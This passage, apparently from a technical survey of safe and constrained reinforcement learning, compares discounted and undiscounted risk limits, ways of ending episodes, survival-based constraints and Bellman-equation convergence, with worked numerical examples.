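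A cautious approach is to multiply the true limit by the smallest weight that discounting can give a harm. In the example that weight is 0.81, so a discounted limit of $0.81\times 0.5=0.405$ guarantees a true risk of at most 0.5. This lowers the best reward only slightly, from 3.97 to 3.83. But for episodes of up to 1,000 steps and $\gamma=0.99$, the same method reduces a limit of 0.05 to about 0.000002, which is far too small to be useful.

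In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that a discounted limit can err on the safe side without such a correction. They learn sepsis treatments from hospital records and want treatment to stay within the range of the recorded data for the first $H$ steps, with probability above $1-\beta$. They replace this requirement with a limit of $\beta$ on the discounted number of departures from that range over an infinite horizon. Compared with an undiscounted count up to step $H$, the discounted sum gives slightly less weight to departures before $H$ but also includes those after $H$. They argue that if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the later departures add more to the sum than discounting removes.

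That can happen only if cost can still be added after step $H$. In their model, an episode continues after treatment leaves the range of the data, so a patient whose treatment leaves it early can keep adding to the sum. Harm that ends the episode adds to the sum only once. In the five-state example, no cost is possible after step 2, so for $H=2$ the discounted risk is below the true risk for every $\gamma<1$ and every policy with nonzero risk.

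### What discounting is good for

Discounting is popular largely because of its mathematical advantages. One is that the discounted total cost stays finite even for a policy that never finishes the task. If no single cost exceeds $c_{\max}$, the total is at most $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

The discount also makes the Bellman equation easy to solve. Substituting a guess for the values into the right-hand side gives a new guess on the left. With $\gamma<1$, this step multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most $\gamma$, a property called contraction. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeating the step converges to it from any starting guess. With $\gamma=0.99$, 459 repetitions are enough to reduce the error to below 1% of its initial size. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a 2020 blog post on whether a single reward function can replace a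 set of constraints, uses the same property to prove that stationary policies are sufficient under a common discount. Without a discount, the corresponding results depend on how certain the episodes are to end, which a later section covers.

Estimates from sampled episodes also vary less. If the costs at 1,000 successive steps are independent and equally variable, the discounted sum with $\gamma=0.99$ has about one twentieth of the variance of the plain sum. Its mean is also smaller, by a factor of ten, so relative to its own size the discounted sum is the noisier of the two. The advantage is greatest when one wants to judge a single action whose consequences soon fade, because the discount then removes mostly noise. When the consequence is a collision 300 steps later, it removes the thing one wanted to measure. (Training on discounted estimates brings errors of its own, and some researchers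 have built discounted substitutes that keep the meaning of the hitting time. Both have their own sections below.)

### A limit of zero

The one limit that discounting leaves unchanged is $d=0$. Costs are never negative and $\gamma^t$ is positive at every finite step, so the expected discounted sum is zero only if every cost is zero with probability 1. The undiscounted sum is then zero too, so the discounted and undiscounted constraints allow the same policies. In the five-state example, these are the policies that always take action 2 in whichever of states 2 and 3 they can reach.

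Discounting does not change which policies meet a limit of exactly zero, but it can change which ones meet a very small limit. With $\gamma=0.99$, certain harm at step 1,000 has a discounted cost of about 0.00004, so a program that treats anything below 0.0001 as zero would accept it. A limit of zero is also often impossible to meet because the agent cannot avoid error states completely, which is why Geibel and Wysotzki introduce a positive threshold.

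### When reward and cost have different discount factors

One compromise is to discount the reward, which simplifies the mathematics, but leave the cost undiscounted so that the limit still applies to total cost. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) still uses this form, stating the driving problem as maximising a discounted reward subject to a budget on the undiscounted sum of costs. The drawback is that the best policy may have to change with time.

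To see why, let $\gamma_r$ and $\gamma_c$ be the two discount factors, and suppose that the agent trades reward against cost at a price $\lambda$ per unit of cost. What it gains at step $t$ is

$$\gamma_r^t\,r-\lambda\gamma_c^t\,c=\gamma_r^t\Big[r-\lambda\Big(\frac{\gamma_c}{\gamma_r}\Big)^t c\Big].$$

The weight on cost in the bracket changes at every step unless the two discount factors are equal. With $\gamma_r=0.99$ and $\gamma_c=1$, it is 2.7 times its initial value at step 100 and 20 times at step 299, so the agent should take its risks early and become more and more careful. If $\gamma_c<\gamma_r$, the weight falls toward zero, and the agent should put off its risks until they hardly count. A stationary policy can do neither, because its action probabilities in a given state are the same at every step.

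The effect appears in the five-state example if we leave the reward undiscounted and discount the cost with $\gamma_c=0.9$. The process can reach state 3 at step 1, or at step 2 through state 2. Choosing action 1 there instead of action 2 earns 3 more units of reward at either step, but it adds 0.72 to the discounted risk at step 1 and only 0.648 at step 2. With a discounted limit of 0.11664, the best policy takes action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In state 3 it takes action 2 at step 1 and action 1 at step 2, for an expected reward of 2.72. The best stationary policy has to randomise in state 3 and earns 2.70.

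The true risk of the time-dependent policy is 0.144. If we drop the discount and set the limit to 0.144, a stationary policy that takes the risky action in state 3 with probability 0.643 also earns 2.72. The time at which the process arrives in state 3 doesn't matter, because all steps have equal weight.

The loss from using a stationary policy is tiny in this example, but it can be larger. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that when the goal is to maximise a sum of rewards with different discount factors, a finite model may have no stationary policy that is even nearly optimal. It also shows that a finite model always has an optimal policy that depends on time at first and is stationary from some step onward. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves a similar result for problems with constraints. If any policy meets the limits,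 there is an optimal policy that is stationary and does not randomise from some step onward, though it may randomise and vary with time before then. But with one common discount factor, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a stationary policy with a little randomisation is enough.

The random-exit reading helps explain the difference. Two discount factors would require two exits, one that stops the reward and one that stops the cost. Shwartz shows that such a mixture in general describes a process with partial information, not one with several time scales. One can picture an agent that never learns whether the reward has stopped. It would take no further risks if it knew the reward had stopped, but without that knowledge it can only become more cautious as time passes and the reward is more likely to have stopped.

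Using different discount factors also makes computation harder. With a common discount factor, checking whether any policy meets all the limits only requires solving linear inequalities. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a theorem by Feinberg from 2000 that this check is NP-hard for $m$ states and $2m-1$ constraints with distinct discount factors, which means that no efficient general method is known. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives a practical algorithm for a single constraint. Geibel and Wysotzki could not use it because it requires both factors to be strictly below 1, and their risk has a factor of exactly 1. In *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, Dolgov and Durfee (2005) keep the different factors but search only among stationary deterministic policies, which makes the problem manageable but can exclude the best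 policy.

Adding a step counter to the state also turns a time-dependent policy into a stationary one. This is exact, but it multiplies the number of states by the number of steps the counter must cover.

Geibel and Wysotzki tested the mixed form, with a discount factor of 0.9 for the reward and none for the risk, on a six-by-six grid with two goals and 11 error states along two edges. A move went in an unintended direction with probability 0.21, and the agent had to keep the risk from each starting state below 0.13 where possible. Their algorithm maximises a weighted difference of reward and risk, gradually raising the weight on reward until the risk at some state crosses the threshold. They expected it to oscillate, because no stationary policy is best for every starting state, but it settled as the learning rate fell. When they repeated the experiment using the discounted risk for learning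 and the undiscounted risk to decide when to stop raising the weight, they obtained the same policy. On their second task, controlling a chemical feed tank over a fixed number of steps, they set both discount factors to 1.

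## Which set of states should end the episode?

The safety function $S$ is defined using episodes that end when the agent enters either the forbidden set $U$ or the goal set $E$. Designers also end episodes only at the goal, only when harm occurs, or after a fixed number of steps, and each choice changes what the summed cost measures.

Suppose the cost is 1 for every step the process spends in $U$. If entering $U$ ends the episode, a policy with a 0.1 chance of entering has an expected cost of 0.1. If the episode instead continues and the process stays in $U$ for ten steps, the expected cost is 1.0, although the chance of harm is the same.

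### Four ways to end an episode

To compare the choices in the five-state example, suppose state 4 is a collision from which the robot can free itself. At each step the robot stays stuck with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to state 5, so a collision lasts ten steps on average. From state 5 it returns to state 1 for its next delivery, unless the episode has ended. The robot follows the earlier policy with a 0.224 probability of harm per delivery.

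| The episode ends | The expected sum is | Value from state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| On entering $U$ or $E$ | The probability of harm before the goal | 0.224 |
| On entering $E$ only | The expected time in $U$ before the goal | 2.24 |
| On entering $U$ only | The probability of ever being harmed | 1 |
| After three steps, wherever the process is | The expected time in $U$ during those steps | 0.296 |

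Ending the episode only at the goal suits harm that grows with time spent in unsafe states, such as exposure to heat. If only the first entry into an unsafe state matters but the episode has to continue, the flag that Huh and Yang add to the state makes the expected cumulative cost equal the probability of ever entering an unsafe state.

When only $U$ ends the episode, the robot keeps making deliveries until it collides, which takes 4.5 deliveries on average. Every policy with some risk of collision on each delivery therefore has a total of 1, so a limit of 0.5 rules them all out. If state 5 led only to itself, the total would be 0.224 again, because the robot could not collide after the first delivery.

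The value under a clock limit depends on when the limit ends the episode. With a limit of two steps, the sum is only 0.08, because most of this policy's harm comes at step 3.

The reward and cost sums can also stop at different times. *Safe Dynamic Programming* sums the reward until the process reaches $E$, but defines safety by whichever of $U$ and $E$ comes first. A robot that has collided can then still earn the reward for its delivery, so it loses less reward by colliding. Mazumdar and colleagues end both sums together. They note that this requires only one set of expected visit counts, whereas earlier work that let the process leave $U$ and go on to $E$ needed two.

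### Does safety need a goal?

Mazumdar and colleagues argue that probabilistic safety becomes "inconsistent" without a stopping time. They consider a process with a terminal forbidden set $U$ and no goal, under a policy that keeps the probability of being in $U$ at time $t$ below a limit. They conclude that the process will still eventually enter $U$ with probability 1.

Let $h_t$ be the probability of entering $U$ at step $t$, given no earlier harm. The probability of getting through $n$ steps unharmed is

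$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t).$$

If every $h_t$ is at least some positive constant $\varepsilon$, this is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero. In their proof, Mazumdar and colleagues assume a constant risk $b$ and sum $b(1-b)^{t-1}$ over all $t$, which gives 1. Their conclusion is correct for a constant risk.

Eventual harm is not certain if the risk shrinks fast enough. Let $h_t$ be the probability of harm at step $t$, given no earlier harm, so that a run avoids harm through step $n$ with probability $\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t)$. With $h_t=1/(t+1)^2$, this product tends to 1/2, so half of all runs are never harmed. With $h_t=1/(t+1)$, the risk also tends to zero, but the product is $1/(n+1)$, which tends to zero, so harm is still certain. In general, if every $h_t$ is below 1, the probability of never being harmed is positive exactly when the sum of all the $h_t$ is finite.

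In a finite model with a stationary policy, harm is certain if the process can get to $U$ from every state it can reach. Otherwise, it can reach a group of states outside $U$ that it never leaves, like a charging bay where a robot parks for good. Such a group works as a goal set even if the designer never declared one.

A second difficulty arises with the constraint if the process cannot leave $U$. The probability of being in $U$ at time $t$ is then the probability of having been harmed by time $t$, which never falls. A limit $d$ that holds at every $t$ therefore also limits the probability of ever being harmed to $d$. With a constant risk of 0.01 per step, a limit of 0.5 is first exceeded at step 69. A policy that eventually makes harm certain can meet a limit below 1 only if the limit applies at a single moment or for a limited period.

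The criticism is stronger when the process can leave $U$. *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (2015) limits the probability that a vehicle is in certain regions at any given time. If that probability is 0.05 at each step and the steps are independent, the probability that the vehicle is in such a region at least once in 100 steps is 0.994.

Safety does not logically require a goal set. But if the risk never goes away and the task has no end, the probability of eventual harm is 1 under every policy, so it does not distinguish good policies from bad ones.

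### Measuring safety by the rate of decay

For such tasks, one can measure how quickly the chance of survival falls. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, treat failure as a state that the system never leaves. They study $Z(t,x)$, the probability that a system starting in $x$ has not failed by step $t$. In a finite model, the table $Q$ of transition probabilities between non-failed states gives this probability directly:

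$$Z(t,x)=\sum_y Q^t(x,y).$$

Multiplying by $Q$ again and again brings out its dominant eigenvalue $\rho$, the one with the largest absolute value. For large $t$,

$$Z(t,x)\approx C\,\phi(x)\,\rho^t,$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\phi$ is the eigenfunction, which satisfies $Q\phi=\rho\phi$. The eigenvalue describes the policy as a whole: the closer it is to 1, the more slowly survival falls. The eigenfunction compares starting states. The approximation requires that the system can get from any non-failed state to any other before failing, and that no other eigenvalue is as large as $\rho$.

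A working machine is either sound or worn. A sound machine stays sound with probability 0.9 and otherwise becomes worn. A worn machine returns to sound with probability 0.5, stays worn with probability 0.4 and fails with probability 0.1. The probability of eventual failure is 1 from either state. The dominant eigenvalue of the transition matrix restricted to these two states is 0.985, so in the long run the probability of survival falls by about 1.5% per step. The corresponding eigenfunction is 1 for a sound machine and 0.854 for a worn one. After 100 steps, the probability of survival is 0.235 from the sound state and 0.201 from the worn state, which is the same ratio of 0.854.

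A threshold on $\rho$ has to be very close to 1 to imply a high probability of survival over many steps. Ignoring the constant and the eigenfunction, $\rho=0.999$ gives a survival probability of 0.37 over 1,000 steps, and a probability of 0.95 requires $\rho\approx0.99995$.

The decay rate doesn't help in the five-state example. Every episode ends within three steps, so $Q^3=0$ and the eigenvalue is 0 under every policy. If we count state 5 as a safe state where the process stays forever, the eigenvalue is 1 under every policy that can reach it. Neither eigenvalue depends on how often the process ends in state 4.

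Jang and colleagues learn the eigenvalue and a version of the eigenfunction for state-action pairs from recorded transitions, without a model. In four simulated control tasks, their method balanced reward and time to failure better than three other algorithms. They also used it to choose actions for a robot arm that pours almonds into a pan. The arm's policy was trained on 150 successful and 203 failed demonstrations. At each step the policy proposed 50 actions, and the arm worked best when it took the one ranked tenth for safety. The top-ranked action did worse, which they attribute to its being too unlike the recorded data. The method depends on examples of failure, and it can overestimate safety while the policy is still changing.

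### What endings make worthwhile

An ending stops the reward as well as the cost, so it affects what the agent gains by reaching it. Suppose every step has a reward of $-1$, the goal is 20 steps away along a safe route, and harm is one step away. If the agent takes the harmful step at the start with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$-20(1-q)-q=-20+19q.$$

Under a limit of 0.05 on the probability of harm, the best choice is $q=0.05$, with an expected reward of $-19.05$. The agent uses the whole limit only because harm ends the episode earlier. An extra penalty of more than 19 for entering $U$ removes the incentive to enter it.

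With a reward of $+1$ per step, the agent gains by delaying the goal. If each step of waiting has a 0.001 risk of harm and the last move to the goal is safe, a limit of 0.05 on the total risk lets it wait 51 steps. If waiting is safe, the best policy is never to finish, which makes the undiscounted reward infinite (the next section covers such policies). *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) reports similar behaviour in a simulated one-legged hopper. Trained without a discount and without knowing how much time was left, the hopper stayed in place and collected the bonus for not falling.

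The policy affects when the episode ends, so an algorithm that adjusts the policy step by step must account for this effect. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schuette (2025) derive the corrected formulas for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the expected reward fastest.

Time limits create an incentive of their own, because nothing after the last step counts. When Pardo and colleagues told the hopper how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. The fall would have come after the limit, so a safety cost for falling would not have been counted.

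A time limit can also make a risk worth taking. In another of their tasks, a car has to advance nine places to an exit, behind a slow queue. Staying in the queue is safe and moves the car forward with probability 0.5 per step. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but has a 0.1 chance of a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. Without a time limit or a discount, an agent that always stays in the queue reaches the exit with probability 1, so it never needs to overtake. With a time limit, overtaking can increase its chance of reaching the exit when little time remains.

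### Termination and truncation

Researchers use many time limits only to restart the simulator regularly, so that the agent sees more varied situations. These limits are not part of the task. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for the Gymnasium software library, distinguishes termination, when the process reaches a terminal state of the task such as success or failure, from truncation, when something outside the model cuts the episode short.

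The difference matters because most algorithms learn by bootstrapping, which means that they use their current estimate for the next state to improve the estimate for the present one. For an undiscounted cost, the estimate moves toward the target

$$c+(1-\text{terminated})\,V_c(x'),$$

where $V_c(x')$ is the estimated future cost from the next state $x'$, and "terminated" is 1 after a termination and 0 otherwise. After a truncation the second term has to stay.

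Treating a time limit as a real ending makes a policy look safer than it is, because the estimate leaves out any harm that would have come later. Suppose that at each step the process enters the unsafe set $U$ with probability 0.001, reaches the goal with probability 0.009 and otherwise continues. The probability of harm is 0.1. If a time limit cuts episodes off after 100 steps and the evaluation ignores later harm, the estimate from the start is 0.063. About 37% of episodes are still running at that point, and each would have a 0.1 probability of harm if it continued. Adding this back gives $0.063+0.37\times 0.1=0.1$.

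The error was widespread. Before version 0.26, Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, used a single signal, "done", for both termination and truncation. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the first four tutorials in a Google search for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the difference correctly. The library now returns a separate signal for each. The developers rejected a substitute for "done" that would have carried the extra information, because old code would have kept running and ignored it.

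The library's user has to decide which endings count as harm. The documentation gives a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation, which makes sense if the boundary is only the edge of the simulator. If there is a staircase behind it, the states beyond the boundary belong in $U$, and crossing it is a termination with a cost.

Some time limits are part of the task, such as a fixed delivery slot. Reaching such a limit is a termination, and the state must include the remaining time. Otherwise the same state can be followed by many steps in one episode and none in another, and the agent learns an average of the two. Pardo and colleagues found that including the remaining time improved results on many of 19 simulated control tasks. The improvement was larger without a discount, where agents without this input often failed to learn stably.

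One approach to tasks that continue past the time limit is to keep the value estimate for the next state when an episode is truncated. A hopper trained this way on episodes of 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant gains from this change, especially for the simulated Ant and HalfCheetah robots, which often reach the time limit.

### Turning violations into endings

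If ending an episode creates incentives, designers can use them to enforce safety. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) end an episode as soon as its total cost exceeds the limit, and give the agent a termination reward. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary, unconstrained MDP. They prove that if the termination reward is low enough, the best policy for this MDP is also the best policy for the constrained problem.

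The proof covers deterministic problems of fixed length, where every run of a deterministic policy has the same total cost. When outcomes are random, the method limits the cost of each episode, which is stricter than limiting the average. In the five-state example, we can add a termination reward for entering state 4 and find the policy that maximises the total.

| Termination reward | Probability of harm | Expected reward, without the termination reward |
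|---|---|---|
| Above $-0.31$ | 0.8 | 4.80 |
| Between $-3.44$ and $-0.31$ | 0.736 | 4.78 |
| Between $-3.75$ and $-3.44$ | 0.224 | 3.02 |
| Below $-3.75$ | 0 | 2.18 |

With a low enough termination reward, the agent avoids all risk and earns 2.18, although it could earn 3.97 within the risk limit of 0.5. No termination reward in the table gives a risk of exactly 0.5. At the boundary of $-3.44$, the two actions in state 1 are equally good, so the policy that earns 3.97 is one of many optimal policies.

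In benchmarks that allow a total cost of 25 or 50 per episode, Sun and colleagues accept the stricter limit and end the episode at the first cost. On the car-driving task, this led to lower cost and higher reward than including the remaining budget and time in the agent's state. Ending early makes learning harder, however, because the agent sees few states beyond those near its start. Sun and colleagues compensate with a recurrent network that summarises recent experience. In a maze with lava, their agent succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on the easy version and 8 of 10 on the hard one, while none of the three other algorithms succeeded in more than 4.

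Immediate termination works less well when there are many constraints. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) train a four-legged robot under more than 60 limits on torques, contact forces and other quantities. An untrained robot breaks some of them all the time, so it would hardly ever collect a reward if every violation ended the episode. They therefore give each violation a probability $\delta$ of ending the future rewards, and $\delta$ grows with the size of the violation. The algorithm multiplies the present and future rewards by $1-\delta$ instead of restarting the simulator. The maximum $\delta$ is 1 for limits that the robot must never break, such as those on knee or body collisions. For the other limits, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

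On flat ground in simulation, the method earned a total reward of 683 and exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time. A penalty-based method earned 593 and exceeded a limit 8% of the time. Immediate termination earned 0. The policy also enabled the real robot to climb stairs and a high platform.

The method assumes that rewards are never negative. With a reward of $-1$ per step, the robot would have an incentive to break its limits, because ending the episode would avoid further negative rewards. Adding a constant to make every reward nonnegative fixes this, but it also changes how much the robot values staying in the episode.

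### Stochastic decision horizons

In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) work out which constrained problem such methods solve. After each action the process "survives" with probability $\alpha(x,a)$, which is lower for larger violations. The reward becomes $\alpha r$ and the discount factor $\gamma\alpha$. The corresponding constraint sets a minimum probability that the process survives until a random time $T$, where $P(T=t)=(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$.

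If the objective is multiplied by $1-\gamma$, adding a constant $k$ to every reward adds exactly $k$ times the survival probability to it, so $k$ is the weight on survival. If a task's reward is 1 minus effort, the 1 already rewards survival, and tuning a separate penalty may be unnecessary.

The designer defines what survival means in this model. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0 in $U$ and 1 everywhere else, and the process stays in the goal once it gets there. Then the probability of not surviving is the discounted risk of the previous section, so late harm again counts for less.

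Milosevic and colleagues distinguish two meanings of termination. The difference arises because many deep reinforcement learning algorithms also penalize the agent for departing from a reference policy. Under absorbing-state semantics, a failure to survive ends the agent's decisions, so there is no penalty for later departures. Under virtual termination, only the reward stops, while the agent continues to act and is still penalized for later departures, with the ordinary discount. The two meanings lead to different algorithms.

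Virtual termination was tested on simulated human walking, with limits on speed, ground force, joint torque and muscle use. On a model with 90 muscles, its best gait matched human data for 62.9% of the gait cycle, against 64.6% for an established method. Reaching that result took 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for the established method. The absorbing-state version did better in some runs, with close to 90% on the simplest model, but its results varied more between runs.

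A limit on survival probability cannot replace a limit on expected total cost. With $\alpha=e^{-c}$, the survival probability is the average of $e^{-G}$, where $G$ is the total cost up to time $T$. If $G$ is 10 in half of a policy's runs and 0 in the rest, the survival probability is about 0.5 and the expected total cost is 5. If $G$ is instead 1,000 in half of the runs, the survival probability is still about 0.5, but the expected total cost is 500. The two kinds of limit agree only when $G$ follows an exponential distribution, whose mean determines both quantities.

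Milosevic and colleagues checked this on Safety Gymnasium, a set of benchmark tasks with limits on total cost. The distribution was closest to this form for the Ant and HalfCheetah robots. On CarButton, where the distribution was far from this form, the absorbing-state version with fixed settings either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward. On PointGoal, both versions exceeded the cost limit of 25 after a million steps, but after three million the absorbing-state version had an average cost of 23.3.

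## When is the undiscounted sum finite, and when does its Bellman equation have one solution?

Without a discount, the total cost can be infinite. If every step costs at least 1 and an episode has a positive probability of never ending, the expected total is infinite. The theory therefore needs assumptions about the hitting time $\tau$, but the meaning of "finite" $\tau$ varies between papers.

### How finite is the hitting time?

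Episode length may have a fixed upper bound, it may be unbounded with a finite mean, or it may have an infinite mean even though every episode ends with probability 1.

| Condition on $\tau$ | Example | Probability of lasting more than $n$ steps | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded by a constant | The five-state example | 0 for $n\ge 3$ | 2 to 2.18, depending on the policy |
| Finite mean | The episode ends with probability 0.1 at every step | $0.9^n$ | 10 |
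| Finite with probability 1 | If still running, the episode ends at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$ | $1/(n+1)$ | Infinite |

In the last row, the mean is $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots$, which diverges. With a cost of 1 per step, each episode that ends has a finite total cost, but the expected total cost is infinite.

That example needs a policy that changes with time. In a finite model with a stationary policy, if an episode is certain to end from every state, its mean length is also finite. With $m$ non-terminal states, the process reaches the terminal set within $m$ steps from each of them with probability at least some $\delta>0$. The probability of lasting more than $km$ steps is then at most $(1-\delta)^k$, so the mean length is at most $m/\delta$. With infinitely many states, certain termination does not guarantee a finite mean length. For example, a fair random walk that stops at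 zero is certain to stop, but its mean stopping time is infinite.

A fixed bound on episode length is a much stronger requirement. For it to hold under every policy in a finite model, the process must never be able to return to a non-terminal state, because a loop that can occur once can repeat any number of times. Each episode then visits each non-terminal state at most once, so the number of these states is a bound. Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, call such problems "loop-free" and point out that many realistic environments are not. For example, the condition fails if a robot can stand still for one step.

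Mazumdar and colleagues assume that $\tau$ is finite "almost surely". This usually means "with probability 1", but they define it to mean that there is a constant $\tau_{\max}$ that no episode exceeds under any policy. They also assume that the agent knows an upper bound on $\tau_{\max}$. Their five-state example satisfies both assumptions, with a bound of 3. The two-state chain from *Stochastic Safety for Markov Chains* does not, because it can stay in either state for any number of steps.

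Chow and colleagues also assume a uniform bound, and call it the standard notion of a transient MDP. They justify the assumption by noting that most reinforcement learning algorithms use time-outs. But a time-out is usually a truncation, so the task itself may have no such limit.

### Transience and proper policies

The formula $V=GR$ from the second section needs a weaker condition than a bound. *Safe Dynamic Programming* requires the process to be transient on the non-terminal states $H$, meaning that the probability of being in $H$ infinitely often is zero. The same idea appears in the theory of stochastic shortest paths, where an agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis analysed these problems in a 1991 paper. They call a policy proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. Here "goal" means any terminal state,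 so a policy that always ends in a collision is also proper.

For a proper policy in a finite model, $G=I+Q+Q^2+\cdots$ is finite, and its row sums are the expected episode lengths:

$$\mathbb{E}_x[\tau]=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\mathbb{P}_x[\tau>n]=\sum_{y\in H}G(x,y).$$

The earlier policy with a risk of 0.224 has a first row of 1, 0.9 and 0.28, so its episodes last 2.18 steps on average. If no single cost exceeds $c_{\max}$, the expected total cost is at most $c_{\max}$ times the expected number of steps.

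The summed one-step risk is finite even without this condition, because it equals a probability. However, the equation used to compute it, $S=QS+K$, may then have more than one solution. The difference $D$ between two solutions satisfies $D=QD$, and therefore $D=Q^nD$ for every $n$. Under a proper policy, $Q^n$ tends to zero, so $D=0$ and the solution is unique. Under an improper policy, the process can enter a group of non-terminal states that it never leaves. The risk there is zero, but the equation only requires each state's value to equal the average of the next states' values, so any constant satisfies it.

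A constrained MDP is transient if the expected number of visits to each non-terminal state is finite, and absorbing if the expected total time in all non-terminal states together is finite. These definitions are equivalent in a finite model, but they can differ when there are infinitely many states. For example, a process that moves from 1 to 2 to 3 and so on forever is transient because it visits each state once, but it is not absorbing because it never ends. Chow and colleagues rely on a theorem from Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, by which some stationary policy is optimal if any policy in a transient model meets the limit.

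### A contraction without a discount

The Bellman equation for the best policy contains a minimum or maximum over actions, so the argument with $Q^n$ is no longer enough. If every policy is proper, the Bellman operator is still a contraction when errors are measured in a different way.

Let $w(x)$ be the largest expected number of steps to termination from $x$ under any policy. It satisfies

$$w(x)=1+\max_a\sum_{y\in H}P(x,a,y)\,w(y),$$

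so for every action the average of $w$ over the next states is at most $w(x)-1$. Now take two guesses $V$ and $V'$ and measure the gap between them relative to $w$:

$$\|V-V'\|_w=\max_{x\in H}\frac{|V(x)-V'(x)|}{w(x)}.$$

After one Bellman step, the gap at $x$ is at most the largest average gap over the next states that any action can give. That is at most $\|V-V'\|_w\,(w(x)-1)$. Dividing by $w(x)$ shows that the step multiplies the weighted gap by at most

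$$1-\frac{1}{\bar w},\qquad \bar w=\max_x w(x).$$

In the five-state example, $w$ is 2.18, 1.2 and 1 in states 1, 2 and 3, so the factor is 0.541. Suppose two guesses differ by 1 in every non-terminal state. After one step they still differ by 1 in state 1, because that state always leads to another non-terminal state. The largest unweighted difference is therefore still 1, but the largest weighted difference has fallen from 1 to $1/2.18=0.459$.

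Ordinary discounting is the special case in which an episode can end only by the random exit described in the section on discounting. Every policy then lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, and the factor $1-1/\bar w$ equals $\gamma$. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) likewise treats the convergence results for discounted MDPs as a special case of those for shortest paths.

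A task with $\bar w=1{,}000$ therefore has the same factor as a discount of $\gamma=0.999$, and in either case 4,603 repetitions reduce the error to below 1% of its initial size. Only the undiscounted problem counts late harm in full, but its convergence guarantee is weaker because it allows larger errors in states from which termination can take a long time. If the initial error is at most 1 everywhere, bringing it below 0.01 in a state with $w=1{,}000$ takes up to 11,508 repetitions. A designer can choose $\gamma$ but not $\bar w$, which depends on the slowest policy, even if nobody would ever use that policy.

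*Suboptimality Bounds* describes the assumption that all policies are proper as often unrealistic. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) restates a weaker pair of conditions from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis: at least one policy must be proper, and every improper policy must have an infinite expected cost from some state. Under these conditions, the optimal policy is proper, stationary and deterministic, and the Bellman equation identifies it.

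Strictly positive costs guarantee the second condition. If staying costs 0.01 per step and leaving costs 3 once, staying forever has an infinite total, so the agent leaves. With $\gamma=0.99$, the total for staying forever would be only 1, and the agent would never leave. Tarbouriech and colleagues give this weaker incentive to finish as a reason not to discount such problems. But the one-step risk is zero for every action that cannot lead straight into the forbidden set. An agent can repeat such actions forever at zero total cost, which violates the second condition, so the classical result does not apply.

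### Wait or go

One non-terminal state is enough to show the failure. The agent has two actions. "Wait" leaves it where it is, at no risk. "Go" leads to the forbidden set $U$ with probability 0.1 and to the goal $E$ with probability 0.9. The Bellman equation for the lowest possible risk is

$$S=\min(S,\;0.1).$$

Every number from 0 to 0.1 solves the equation. If we start from $S=0$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, we stay at 0. If we start from $S=1$, we get 0.1 after one step and stay there.

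Waiting forever has risk 0 and going has risk 0.1, so both answers are the risk of some policy. But no stationary policy has a risk in between. If the agent waits with probability $q$ at each step, its risk satisfies $S=qS+(1-q)\times 0.1$, which gives $S=0.1$ for every $q<1$. With $q=0.999$ the episode lasts 1,000 steps on average and is exactly as risky as going at once. The risk drops to 0 only at $q=1$, so an algorithm that raises $q$ gradually would not reduce the risk until $q$ reaches 1.

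Under a risk limit of 0.05, the only admissible stationary policy is to wait forever. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start, then either goes or waits forever, has a risk of exactly 0.05, but its policy is not stationary because it must remember the toss.

The same problem arises without probabilities. *Robust Shortest Path Planning and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* (2016), which covers planning for the worst case instead of the average, has a similar one-state example. One policy goes straight to the destination at a cost of 1. The other may loop before reaching the destination, and neither the loop nor the final step costs anything. The looping policy has the lower cost, but it is improper.

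### Does never finishing count as safe?

An endless episode counts as safe under the definition of the safety function. Harm means $\tau_U<\tau_E$, which is false in an endless episode because both times are infinite. This is sensible for a robot that parks in a corner and stays there.

Treating waiting as free of risk is less sensible for a patient awaiting treatment, because the illness continues. In that case the transition table is wrong, and the modeller should give waiting its own risk. With a risk of 0.001 per step, the equation becomes $S=\min(0.001+0.999S,\;0.1)$. Its only solution is 0.1, and waiting forever now leads to harm with probability 1.

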